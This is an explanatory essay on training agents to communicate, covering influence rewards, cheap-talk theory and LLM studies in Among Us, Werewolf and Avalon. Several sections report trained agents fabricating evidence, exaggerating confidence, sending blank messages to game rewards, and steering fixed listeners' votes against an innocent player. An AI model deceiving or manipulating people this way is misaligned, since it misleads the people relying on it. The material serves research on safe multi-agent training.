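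No crewmate starts out knowing the answer, so every crewmate is both a sender and a listener. Before the discussion and after each message, the program asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for, and records the probability it gives to each player. These surveys do not affect the game. If $q$ is a vote for the real imposter, the crewmates' total belief in the right answer is

$$B_t = \sum_{k \in C_t} \pi^k(q \mid \tau^k_t),$$

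where $C_t$ is the set of living crewmates and $\tau^k_t$ is everything crewmate $k$ has observed, done and heard so far. The crewmate that has just spoken earns the change since the previous survey, at time $t'$:

$$r_t = B_t - B_{t'}.$$

Suppose Blue is the imposter and one crewmate is dead. The three surviving crewmates believe Blue is guilty with probabilities 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The first saw Blue walking away from the body and reports it, and the probabilities become 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Their sum rises from 1.3 to 1.9, so the speaker receives a reward of 0.6. If the speaker had accused Green instead, and the other two had each lowered their probability for Blue to 0.1, the sum would have fallen to 1.0 and the speaker would have lost 0.3. The speaker apparently counts as a listener too, so a crewmate could also earn some reward by convincing itself.

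The new reward differs from the original influence reward mainly in that it can be negative. If a listener is undecided between two suspects, a message that raises its belief in the guilty one to 0.8 and a message that lowers it to 0.2 both produce a belief with a KL divergence of about 0.19 from 50–50, but the new reward is +0.3 for the first and −0.3 for the second.

The belief reward is still zero when listeners ignore every message. In the two-state game, sending X instead of Y in state 1 raises the probability of a right guess by $y$, the listener's separation, so the reward shrinks in proportion to $y$. This is better than the original influence reward, which shrinks with $y^2$. Neither reward depends on which guess the listener happens to make. In the earlier example with $y = 0.01$, the task reward's useful effect on the sender's parameter was 0.0005, too small to see among random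 steps of about 0.05. If the messages are equally common, the belief reward moves the parameter by only 0.00025, but always in the useful direction.

### Teaching crewmates whom to suspect

The second part of the method trains the listeners. At each survey, every living crewmate receives the listening loss

$$L_{\text{listen}} = -\log \pi(q \mid \tau_t),$$

which is small when it gives the real imposter a high probability. With natural logarithms, a crewmate that puts 0.3 on Blue has a loss of 1.20, and one that puts 0.6 on Blue has a loss of 0.51. This is supervised learning, because the program supplies the right answer.

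The result of the game is a poor training signal for this skill, because a crewmate can vote correctly and still lose if the others outvote it, or vote wrongly and win. In the two-state game, the listening loss would add little, since the listener can already infer the state from whether its guess was right.

This loss rewards only reactions that improve the prediction, whereas Eccles and colleagues' positive-listening loss rewards any reaction to a message. In the two-state game, it would change the listener's separation $y$ near 50–50 at the rate $(x - y)/8$, where $x$ is the sender's separation. The listener would therefore come to rely on messages to the extent that they are informative. If they carried no information, it would learn to ignore them, so this loss cannot create a code where none exists either.

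### Most of the gain came from listening

Sarkar and colleagues used RWKV, a pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and repeated the training with three random seeds. In the main test, the imposter and one crewmate followed a fixed policy trained only with the listening loss. Models with no further training won less than 20% of games, even with 7 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning did significantly better, and the full method won twice as often as ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of that improvement came from the listening loss, and the speaking reward added relatively little.

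They then trained new imposters to exploit the crewmates' strategy and trained the crewmates again in response. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, depending on the seed.

These results suggest that listening was the weaker skill. Crewmates trained to listen often shared their suspicions even without a speaking reward, so a listener that could judge evidence already had some to use. In the digit task, by contrast, neither agent could communicate at first, and the signalling loss worked at least as well as the listening loss. Which skill to train first may depend on which one the agents already have.

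The listening loss also teaches crewmates to use what they saw themselves, so its benefit does not come only from messages. A crewmate that witnesses a murder can identify the imposter before anyone speaks. Training with this loss alone raised the model's accuracy at identifying the imposter from 20% to 62%, but the untrained model generated the discussions in those games, and its messages were often unfocused, so much of the improvement probably came from better use of observations. Scrambling the messages between trained crewmates would show how much the discussions contributed.

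*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) found a similar difference between the two skills in five other models. Training made the models better at inferring hidden roles and predicting other players' decisions. They also learned to steer votes, but that improvement depended more on how the experimenters defined the reward and set up the interaction.

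### Silence, gibberish and invented evidence

When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to send blank lines during the discussion. The imposter was then the only one talking, so everyone voted for the speaker. In another version, the crewmates all waited in the starting room and voted out anyone who left. These conventions won nearly every game against the first imposters, but would fail against an imposter that knew about them. The silent crewmates still used the channel, since a message reliably identified the imposter, but they no longer shared what they saw.

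The remedy was to keep one crewmate's policy fixed during training. That crewmate did not adopt new conventions, so the others could no longer rely on everyone following those conventions.

The messages also drifted out of English. Reinforcement learning included a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, and when this penalty was too weak, the agents sent random tokens and stopped improving. Agents also put the tokens for game actions in their messages. An extra loss for predicting the next observation reduced this problem, because it kept training the model to produce ordinary descriptions of the game.

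The final crewmates still sometimes made up evidence against the real imposter, because the speaking reward depends only on whether others come to believe the right answer. Sarkar and colleagues think such lying could be dangerous outside the game.

The reward also encourages exaggeration, because it adds up probabilities directly. Take a listener that considers three answers equally likely, and a speaker whose evidence makes one answer 50% likely and the others 25% each. The speaker can pass on this uncertainty accurately, or it can make the listener 90% sure of the leading answer:

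| Listener's probability for the leading answer | Average reward from change in probability | Average reward from change in $\log_2$ probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.04 | +0.09 |
| 0.9 | +0.14 | −0.65 |

With the reward that the crewmates received, the overconfident message earns more than three times as much as the accurate one. A logarithmic reward makes the accurate message better because it heavily penalizes leaving a listener nearly certain of a wrong answer. This reward would not stop a speaker that is already sure of the answer from inventing evidence for it.

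*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) studies Werewolf, another game with hidden roles. It uses surveys before and after messages to measure how an accusation changes an observer's belief about both the accuser and the accused. A similar survey could help show whether listeners become suspicious of players who exaggerate.

### Starting with a language

Networks that invent a code start near babbling, but a pretrained language model's messages already have meanings, so a listener can respond to an accusation the first time it hears one. In the two-state game, this would be like starting with $x$ and $y$ well above zero, so both agents have something to learn from. Having meanings does not guarantee that the messages are useful, as the low win rates of the untrained models show.

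Training can also destroy this advantage. Sarkar and colleagues started reinforcement learning from the model that had learned to identify imposters, but dropped the listening loss. The model quickly lost that ability and began to vote for every player with equal probability. No message could then affect its vote, which is how a listener behaves in a babbling equilibrium.

A language model that solves mathematics problems with another can lose its influence in a different way. In a system called ReMA, a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much each agent's messages affected the next step in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*. Both agents had substantial influence at first, but the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero during training. It often sent blank messages or repeated the plan, which Zhang and colleagues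 call lazy behaviour.

They trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the conversation. If one conversation reaches the right answer in two turns and another in four, each turn of the shorter one gets twice as much weight. Lazy conversations tend to be shorter, so training reinforces the successful ones more strongly.

Zhang and colleagues write that short conversations also get a smaller penalty when they fail, but their formula gives each turn of a short failed conversation a larger penalty. The bias towards laziness therefore depends on successful conversations. Removing the division helped but did not fully solve the problem.

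### Influence rewards for lazy agents

Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, also rewards influence. The program hides one step of the conversation, checks how much this changes the probability of the next step, and averages the result over steps with similar meanings. This does not depend on whether the influence is helpful, so the agents also receive a reward for the final answer. (The printed formula subtracts the probabilities in the opposite order from what one would expect, and would reward steps that make the next step *less* likely. This is probably a misprint.)

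A second reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. The reasoning agent can discard its earlier work and start again. It receives +1 if hiding that work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and −1 in the opposite cases.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, Dr. MAMR averaged 58.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for ReMA and 55.1% for a single agent trained by reinforcement learning. In a separate test on four benchmarks, training without the influence reward lowered every score, by 1.8 to 10 points. Some of these differences are small in absolute terms, and the 6.7-point gap on a 30-problem competition, for example, is two problems.

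This is better evidence for an influence reward than the digit task provided, perhaps because the language models already influenced each other at the start and the reward could preserve that influence. The reward has not been shown to create influence between agents that start out ignoring each other.

### Judging a message by the answers that follow

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found that few methods for language-model teams explicitly estimate what would have happened if an agent had sent a different message. Another approach is to score the answers that follow the message.

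In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained language models to debate a question over several turns. A separate verifier model scores each answer by estimating the probability that it is correct. An agent's reward combines the score of its current answer with the average scores of all the agents' later answers. If both turns have equal weight, an agent whose answer scores 0.2 earns 0.5 when the group's answers average 0.8 on the next and final turn. A wrong answer can therefore still be worth giving if it helps the other agents.

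More turns of debate improved the trained models but not the untrained ones. After training on language inference, three agents raised their accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 67.7% to 72.0% by the third turn, while untrained agents fell from 67.7% to 64.0%. The trained agents therefore seem to have learned something general about using each other's answers.

Park and colleagues also tested bonuses for changing the majority's answer from wrong to right, with matching penalties for the reverse. They report that a bonus for agents whose own answer was right did not help, while a bonus for agents whose own answer was wrong did. But two column headings in their table appear to be swapped. By their definitions, each bonus improved the outcome it targeted, but by only 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points, which is weak evidence for preferring either bonus.

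A high score after a message may have other causes. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, address this with C3, which replaces a message and reruns the rest of the conversation. In one experiment, the first agent writes a plan and the second solves the problem. The program samples two plans, and the second agent tries each one four times. If the first plan leads to three correct answers and the second to one, their average rewards are 0.75 and 0.25, so the first plan gets a credit of +0.5 and the second −0.5.

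Over five training seeds, this method reached 82.8% accuracy on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 74.5% for a method that gave every message in a conversation the same credit. But if the second agent ignores the plan, both plans have the same expected reward, and any difference in the rewards observed is due to chance. Chen, Sun and colleagues therefore check for influence by measuring the mutual information between the message and the response.

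The signal can also be very weak in a long chain of agents. When the repeated runs were split into two halves, the correlation between the halves' rankings of alternative first messages was 0.64 with two agents but only 0.01 with ten, mainly because the choice of first message made little difference to the final answer.

### Checking messages against known facts

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, avoid depending on the listener's actual response. In their method, CoSIR, a team must find the option with the highest total rating in a table, but each agent sees only some of the ratings. A program calculates how likely each option is to be the best, given what an agent has seen and heard. A message earns more when it makes the correct option less surprising to the other agents:

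$$\Delta\Phi = \Phi_{\text{before}} - \Phi_{\text{after}}, \qquad \Phi = -\sum_i \log_2 P(y^* \mid K_i).$$

Here $y^*$ is the best option and $K_i$ is the information available to agent $i$. If a rating raises the probability that each of two teammates assigns to the best option from 1/4 to 1/2, the reward is 2 bits, and repeating the rating adds nothing.

The program also checks whether the speaker had evidence for its statement. A lucky guess earns no positive reward, and a fabricated rating brings a penalty, even if it would have led the team to the right option. This addresses the problem of invented evidence in Among Us. An accurate rating can make the best option look worse for a while, so the program does not penalise agents when supported information has this effect.

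Agents can also earn a reward for asking a question, based on how much a truthful answer would help. Separate rewards train them to use what they hear when choosing an option and adding up its ratings.

Chen, Lin and colleagues tested three models on seven tasks outside the training environment. CoSIR raised the average score by 3.5 to 4.6 percentage points, while training only on the team's final result raised it by 0.2 to 1.6 points. In a sample of conversations from three tasks, the share in which an agent ignored another's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%, but the share in which an agent withheld information hardly changed, from 18.5% to 18.7%. CoSIR added the rewards for sharing and using information together, so the comparison does not show which mattered more.

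### Value and novelty as targets

When the program does not have the right answer, it can reward a sender for affecting something else, such as the listener's value estimate (its prediction of its future reward). Hill and colleagues tried this in their task with two agents and two goals. A high weight on the extra reward made learning unstable, and a low weight had no effect. They give no figures, but the difficulty is plausible because the listener is still learning to estimate value, so a message might raise the estimate without helping the listener earn more reward.

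The generalised reward in *PIMAEX* includes several such targets. Value influence is the listener's value estimate given the actual message minus its average estimate given counterfactual messages. Another term multiplies the message's influence on the listener's policy by the reward the listener then receives, including a curiosity reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Suppose a message raises the probability that the listener explores from 0.5 to 0.8. If the listener explores and earns a curiosity reward of 1, the pointwise version gives the sender $\ln(0.8/0.5) \times 1 = 0.47$.

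The experiment used four agents that could either consume goods for an immediate reward or explore to increase everyone's future production. Over three seeds, the term that shared the listener's reward led to the highest total reward. But agents rewarded for plain influence and their own curiosity explored the most within an episode, so sharing in another agent's discoveries did not clearly lead to more discovery. The comparison agents without influence rewards apparently had no message channel either, so the channel may explain some of the difference between them and the others.

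### What each reward requires

These methods need different information during training, and most of them still depend on a listener that responds:

| Method | Information about the truth | Information about the listener | Effect if the listener ignores messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief reward, Sarkar and colleagues | The right answer | Its beliefs before and after a message | No reward for influencing it |
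| CoSIR, Chen, Lin and colleagues | All the facts in the task | The facts it has seen or heard | Useful facts still earn a reward |
| C3, Chen, Sun and colleagues | Whether the final answer is right | Its responses to alternative messages | All messages have the same expected value |
| Influence part of Dr. MAMR, Zhang and colleagues | None | Its output probabilities with a step hidden | No influence reward |
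| MAPoRL, Park and colleagues | A verifier's estimate of correctness | Its later answers | Its later scores do not depend on the message |
| Value influence, Hill and colleagues | None beyond the task reward | Its value estimate | No influence reward |
| Shared novelty, *PIMAEX* | None | Its action probabilities and curiosity reward | No influence reward |

CoSIR can reward a sender even when nobody listens because the messages' meanings are fixed in advance. The program can compare "Option A has a good safety rating" with the table and calculate how much the message should help. When two networks invent a code, their messages have no meanings fixed in advance, so to reward a useful X in the two-state game the same way, the designer would first have to decide which state X stands for.

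## When sender and listener want different things

A listener that ignores messages may be missing out, as in the digit task, where both agents would have gained from a code that they never found. But if the sender would exploit a listener that believed it, ignoring the messages can be the listener's best policy, and more training should not change that. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the sender would act if the listener believed it.

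### An adviser who always wants a bit more

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed how much a well-informed sender can tell a listener when their interests partly conflict. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible states into intervals and, in effect, reports only which interval contains the true state.

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through the standard example. The state $t$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the sender observes it. After hearing a message, the listener picks a number $y$. The losses are

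$$\text{listener: } (y-t)^2, \qquad \text{sender: } (y-t-b)^2.$$

The sender could be an adviser who knows how serious a recession is, and the listener an official who decides how far to cut interest rates. Both want a bigger cut in a worse recession, but the adviser always wants a cut $b$ larger than the official does, and the official knows this.

Exact reports of the state cannot last. With $b = 0.1$ and a state of 0.3, the sender wants the listener to choose 0.4, and can get this by reporting 0.4 to a listener that believes every report. If the listener starts subtracting 0.1 from every report, the sender gains by exaggerating more.

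A vaguer message can survive. Let the sender say "low" when the state is below a threshold $t_1$ and "high" when it is above. The listener's best responses are the midpoints of the two intervals, $t_1/2$ and $(1+t_1)/2$. At the threshold itself, the sender must be indifferent between the messages, so its ideal action has to lie halfway between those responses:

$$t_1 + b = \frac12\left(\frac{t_1}{2} + \frac{1+t_1}{2}\right), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad t_1 = \frac12 - 2b.$$

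For $b = 0.1$ the threshold is 0.3. The listener chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender that observes exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both choices. If the state is 0.2, the sender wants 0.3 and truthfully says "low", because exaggerating would move the listener to 0.65, which is farther from 0.3 than 0.15 is.

| Message at $b = 0.1$ | Listener's average loss | Sender's average loss |
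|---|---|---|
| None | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| "Low" or "high", split at 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Exact state, truthfully reported | 0 | 0.010 |

Using two messages removes 63% of the listener's loss. A third message would not fit, because the indifference condition makes each interval $4b$ longer than the one below it. With $b = 0.1$, three intervals would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the whole range has length 1.

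When $b$ reaches 1/4, the threshold reaches zero and only babbling is left, even though both agents would still prefer exact, truthful reports to silence. At $b = 0.3$, truthful reports would cut the sender's average loss from 0.173 to 0.09. But the sender cannot commit to telling the truth, and if the listener believed its reports, the sender would gain by exaggerating.

The same equations show how agents can lose a working code. Suppose they start with a threshold of 0.5 and take turns switching to their best responses. At $b = 0.1$, the threshold moves to 0.4, 0.35 and 0.325, and approaches 0.3. At $b = 0.3$, it moves to 0.2 and then 0.05, after which the sender prefers to say "high" in every state. The listener then learns nothing from the message and goes back to choosing 0.5. Because these agents had already found a code, a failure to explore does not explain why they stopped communicating.

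### Telling a conflict from a stall

When interests differ, comparing the best reward a listener could earn with and without the sender's information is not enough, because the comparison leaves out the sender's interests. The difference is 0.083 whether $b$ is 0 or 0.3.

When sender and listener want different things, we also need to ask whether any informative code is an equilibrium. If the sender's gain is always exactly the listener's loss, every equilibrium gives both agents the same payoffs as babbling, according to slides from another MIT OpenCourseWare course. If their interests only partly conflict, the question can be very hard to answer. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* that deciding whether any equilibrium gives the listener more than babbling does is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable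 time.

A more practical test is to retrain the same agents with a shared reward. If they then learn to communicate, the networks and the training method were capable of it, and conflicting interests become the more likely explanation for their earlier failure.

### Selfish and prosocial negotiators

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues made this comparison early on, in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018). Two agents, each with private values for the items, had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. They took turns sending a string of symbols and making a proposal, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing.

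In one version, the agents saw each other's proposals. In another, they saw only the symbols, so an agent that accepted a deal did so without seeing its terms. Selfish agents earned reward for their own items, while prosocial agents earned the sum of both agents' rewards. The table gives the average joint reward as a share of the maximum, over 20 seeds:

| Agents | No messages | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals |
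|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents gained nothing from the symbols and mostly repeated one of them. Prosocial agents used the symbols to reach almost the best possible division. Cao and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the second agent's item values from the messages. It was right 81% of the time for prosocial pairs and 25% for selfish pairs, compared with 20% for predictions made without the messages.

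The rules of the game explain much of the selfish agents' failure to communicate. A symbol commits its sender to nothing, and the partner cannot see the proposal. A selfish agent therefore does best to propose taking everything, whatever it has said, and these agents did so on every turn. Listeners had no reason to believe a friendly message, so they were right to ignore it. Visible proposals are different because an accepted proposal determines the division.

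The comparison is imperfect because a shared reward also makes learning easier, by giving both agents feedback when the pair has done well. Still, the prosocial pairs show that the architecture and learning method could produce a code.

Cao and colleagues say their result agrees with Crawford and Sobel's, but they overstate that earlier result when they say it shows that communication should disappear once interests differ by any finite amount. At $b = 0.1$ interests differ, yet a two-part message is still possible. Cao and colleagues also suspect that the lack of repeated play contributed to their result. Their agents had no memory of earlier games, so they could not punish a partner that had lied.

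### Partly competing on a circle

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) tested the range between full cooperation and full competition. The sender and listener had targets on a circle, separated by a fixed angle, and each agent's goal was for the listener to choose a point near that agent's target. Their interests coincided at 0° and were opposed at 180°. Agents trained with standard methods communicated when their interests partly conflicted, but their messages carried less information as the angle grew, and almost none from 120° upwards.

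A simple calculation suggests why. If each agent's loss is the angle between its own target and the listener's choice, both lose 90° on average when the listener knows nothing. A listener with exact information chooses its own target, so the sender's loss equals the angle between the two targets. If that angle exceeds 90°, full honesty is worse for the sender than silence. At 120°, a point halfway between the targets would give each agent a loss of only 60°, but a listener with exact information has no reason to choose it.

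The emergence of a code at smaller angles is more surprising. In the Crawford–Sobel example, each interval has to be longer than the one before. Lengths cannot keep increasing all the way round a circle, because the last interval is followed by the first. A fixed code that divides the circle into intervals is therefore not an equilibrium at any angle between 0° and 180°. The agents may have used codes that kept shifting, as Calvano and colleagues observed in their Q-learning agents when interests conflicted.

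The study also distinguishes communication, which benefits both agents, from manipulation, which benefits one at the other's expense. Researchers can tell the two apart by comparing each agent's reward with what it would earn without messages, but not by measuring CIC.

A later study of the negotiation game found that one of the two agents hid its proposals. After the rule for ending a negotiation was changed, selfish agents communicated successfully. The earlier selfish agents therefore failed to communicate partly because of the game's rules, and agents don't need to share a reward to develop a code.

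### Is it safe to pay for influence by message?

As a safeguard, Jaques and colleagues rely on training the listener only on task reward, which should teach it to act on a message only if doing so earns it more reward.

A listener that has found its best response to the sender cannot earn less than it would by ignoring every message, because ignoring them all is one of its options. But this is not guaranteed for a listener that is still learning or has stopped learning.

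The speed of learning matters even in the two-state game. A listener that has learned to trust a perfect code might guess "state 1" with probability 0.99 after X and 0.01 after Y. If the sender then reverses the code, the listener needs about 1,080 rounds to return to guessing at random, assuming a learning rate of 0.1 and no sampling noise, and it loses about 970 points along the way. If the starting probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, it would need about 130 rounds and lose about 71 points. The logistic function makes strong habits slow to change, even when they lose the listener many points. A sender that can switch codes faster than the listener adapts can therefore exploit it, even though the listener never stops learning.

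The argument also depends on the sender and listener meeting repeatedly. Jaques and colleagues point out that in their experiments a sender gains nothing from unreliable messages, because listeners would gradually stop responding to it. They note that this may not hold in one-shot interactions. A sender has no future influence to lose in its last or only meeting with a listener.

Repetition deters lying only if the sender's training takes the later loss into account. If the listener becomes more suspicious only through weight updates after an episode ends, that episode's return never includes the sender's loss from lying. The sender learns that lying has stopped working only after its lies have harmed the listener. A listener with a memory could respond sooner, by learning to distrust a sender whose earlier messages in the same episode were wrong.

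In Cleanup and Harvest, the same agents trained together over many long episodes, and each sender's symbol had its own place in the listener's input, so a listener could learn to trust some senders more than others. The positive correlation between following messages and earning reward in those games is therefore weak evidence about listeners that cannot adapt or cannot tell senders apart.

### Steering the votes of fixed listeners

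Language models often fall into that category, because their weights usually don't change during use. The 2026 study *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* tested this directly in One Night Werewolf, a game in which players discuss who the hidden Werewolf is and then vote once. One player, the Minion, knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf's team wins.

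The experimenters trained only the Minion and kept the other players' behavior fixed. The Minion chose an innocent player to accuse, and it earned reward when the others voted for that player instead of the Werewolf. The other players had no later vote in which to punish the Minion.

A second test used Avalon, another hidden-role game, in which players vote on whether to approve a team for a mission. The other players voted before and after the trained agent's message. The agent's reward depended on whether the final vote went in a target direction and how much the message had shifted the votes.

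The table shows the changes between the first 20 and last 20 training steps, apparently in percentage points:

| Model | Votes for the Minion's target | Votes kept off the Werewolf | Werewolf team's win rate | Avalon votes with the target outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | +28.7 | +36.5 | +48.0 | +16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.8 | +12.2 | +16.5 | +21.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | +5.8 | +3.4 | +5.8 | +18.1 |
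| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.1 | +3.3 | +4.1 | +10.6 |

All five models improved on every measure. For DeepSeek-7B, the effect changed who won in about half of all games. The increases for the last three models in One Night Werewolf are much less certain. When the experimenters trained Qwen2.5-7B four times, the increase in its votes for the target ranged from 7.0 to 26.3 points, so differences of a few points between models may be due to chance.

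Qwen2.5-7B's messages became much longer during training, but length does not fully explain the models' gains in influence, because DeepSeek-7B gained influence in Avalon while its messages became shorter. The study does not establish whether the models succeeded through better arguments, greater confidence, repetition, or weaknesses in these particular listeners.

These results show that a reward for influence can teach a sender to work against listeners that do not adapt, but not how long the advantage would last if the listeners trained in response. In Among Us, Sarkar and colleagues trained both sides in turn, and the crewmates' win rate settled at a little over half.

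Influence can also hurt a well-intentioned sender. In a separate experiment that changed only the prompts, without training, the models played the honest side in Werewolf. Asking Qwen3-4B to plan how to influence the other players lowered its side's win rate from 21% to 12%. Asking it to infer the hidden roles raised the win rate to 30%, and asking for both raised it to 34%. A likely reason is that a player who suspects the wrong person does more damage when it is persuasive.

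Only this model did worse with influence planning alone. The other four gained between 2 and 9 points. If there were 100 games per condition, a fall from 21% to 12% could also be due to chance. More consistently, inferring roles helped all five models, and each did best with both instructions.

### What protects a listener, and what it costs

Checking a message against other evidence gives a listener some protection even if its weights are fixed. In the same study, the experimenters trained the whole honest side in nine-player Werewolf to infer roles as well as to influence votes. Against nine models playing the wolves, it won between 72% and 96% of its games and voted out between 62% and 91% of the wolves. The wolves could not train against it, so these figures are probably optimistic. Checking also requires evidence from a source other than the sender, which the listener in the two-state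 game lacks.

It also helps a listener to know who is speaking. In the two-state game where state 1 has a probability of 0.9, suppose most senders use a perfect code and the rest reverse it. A listener that cannot tell them apart should ignore every sender once more than 10% are liars, because the messages are then too inaccurate to overturn its default guess. It loses the honest senders' information, worth 0.2 per round, which a listener that recognises each sender could still use. Villagers in One Night Werewolf cannot ignore just the Minion because they do not know which player it is.

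Recognizing partners can also help a selfish agent exploit them. In another experiment by Cao and colleagues, a selfish negotiator played with ten partners, one of them prosocial. When the negotiator moved first and could see proposals, being able to identify its partners raised its share of the reward available to it in games with the prosocial partner from 0.81 to 0.96.

A listener can also limit how much it trusts any message. A listener that trusts a perfect code 90% of the time instead of 99% earns 0.18 fewer points per round while the sender is honest, but avoids losing about 900 points each time the code reverses. The limit is therefore worthwhile if reversals happen more often than about once every 5,000 rounds. An entropy bonus for the listener would impose such a limit, but it would also slow the initial development of a code.

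Complete distrust creates a different problem. Once the listener ignores every message, an honest sender that learns from reward has no reason to stay honest, and the pair returns to the babbling equilibrium. A listener that keeps its separation at 0.05 loses 0.05 points per round to a sender that always lies. But when the agents share a reward, the sender still earns slightly more from honest messages than from dishonest ones, and if it settles on an honest code, the listener can raise its separation to 0.5 in about 45 rounds.
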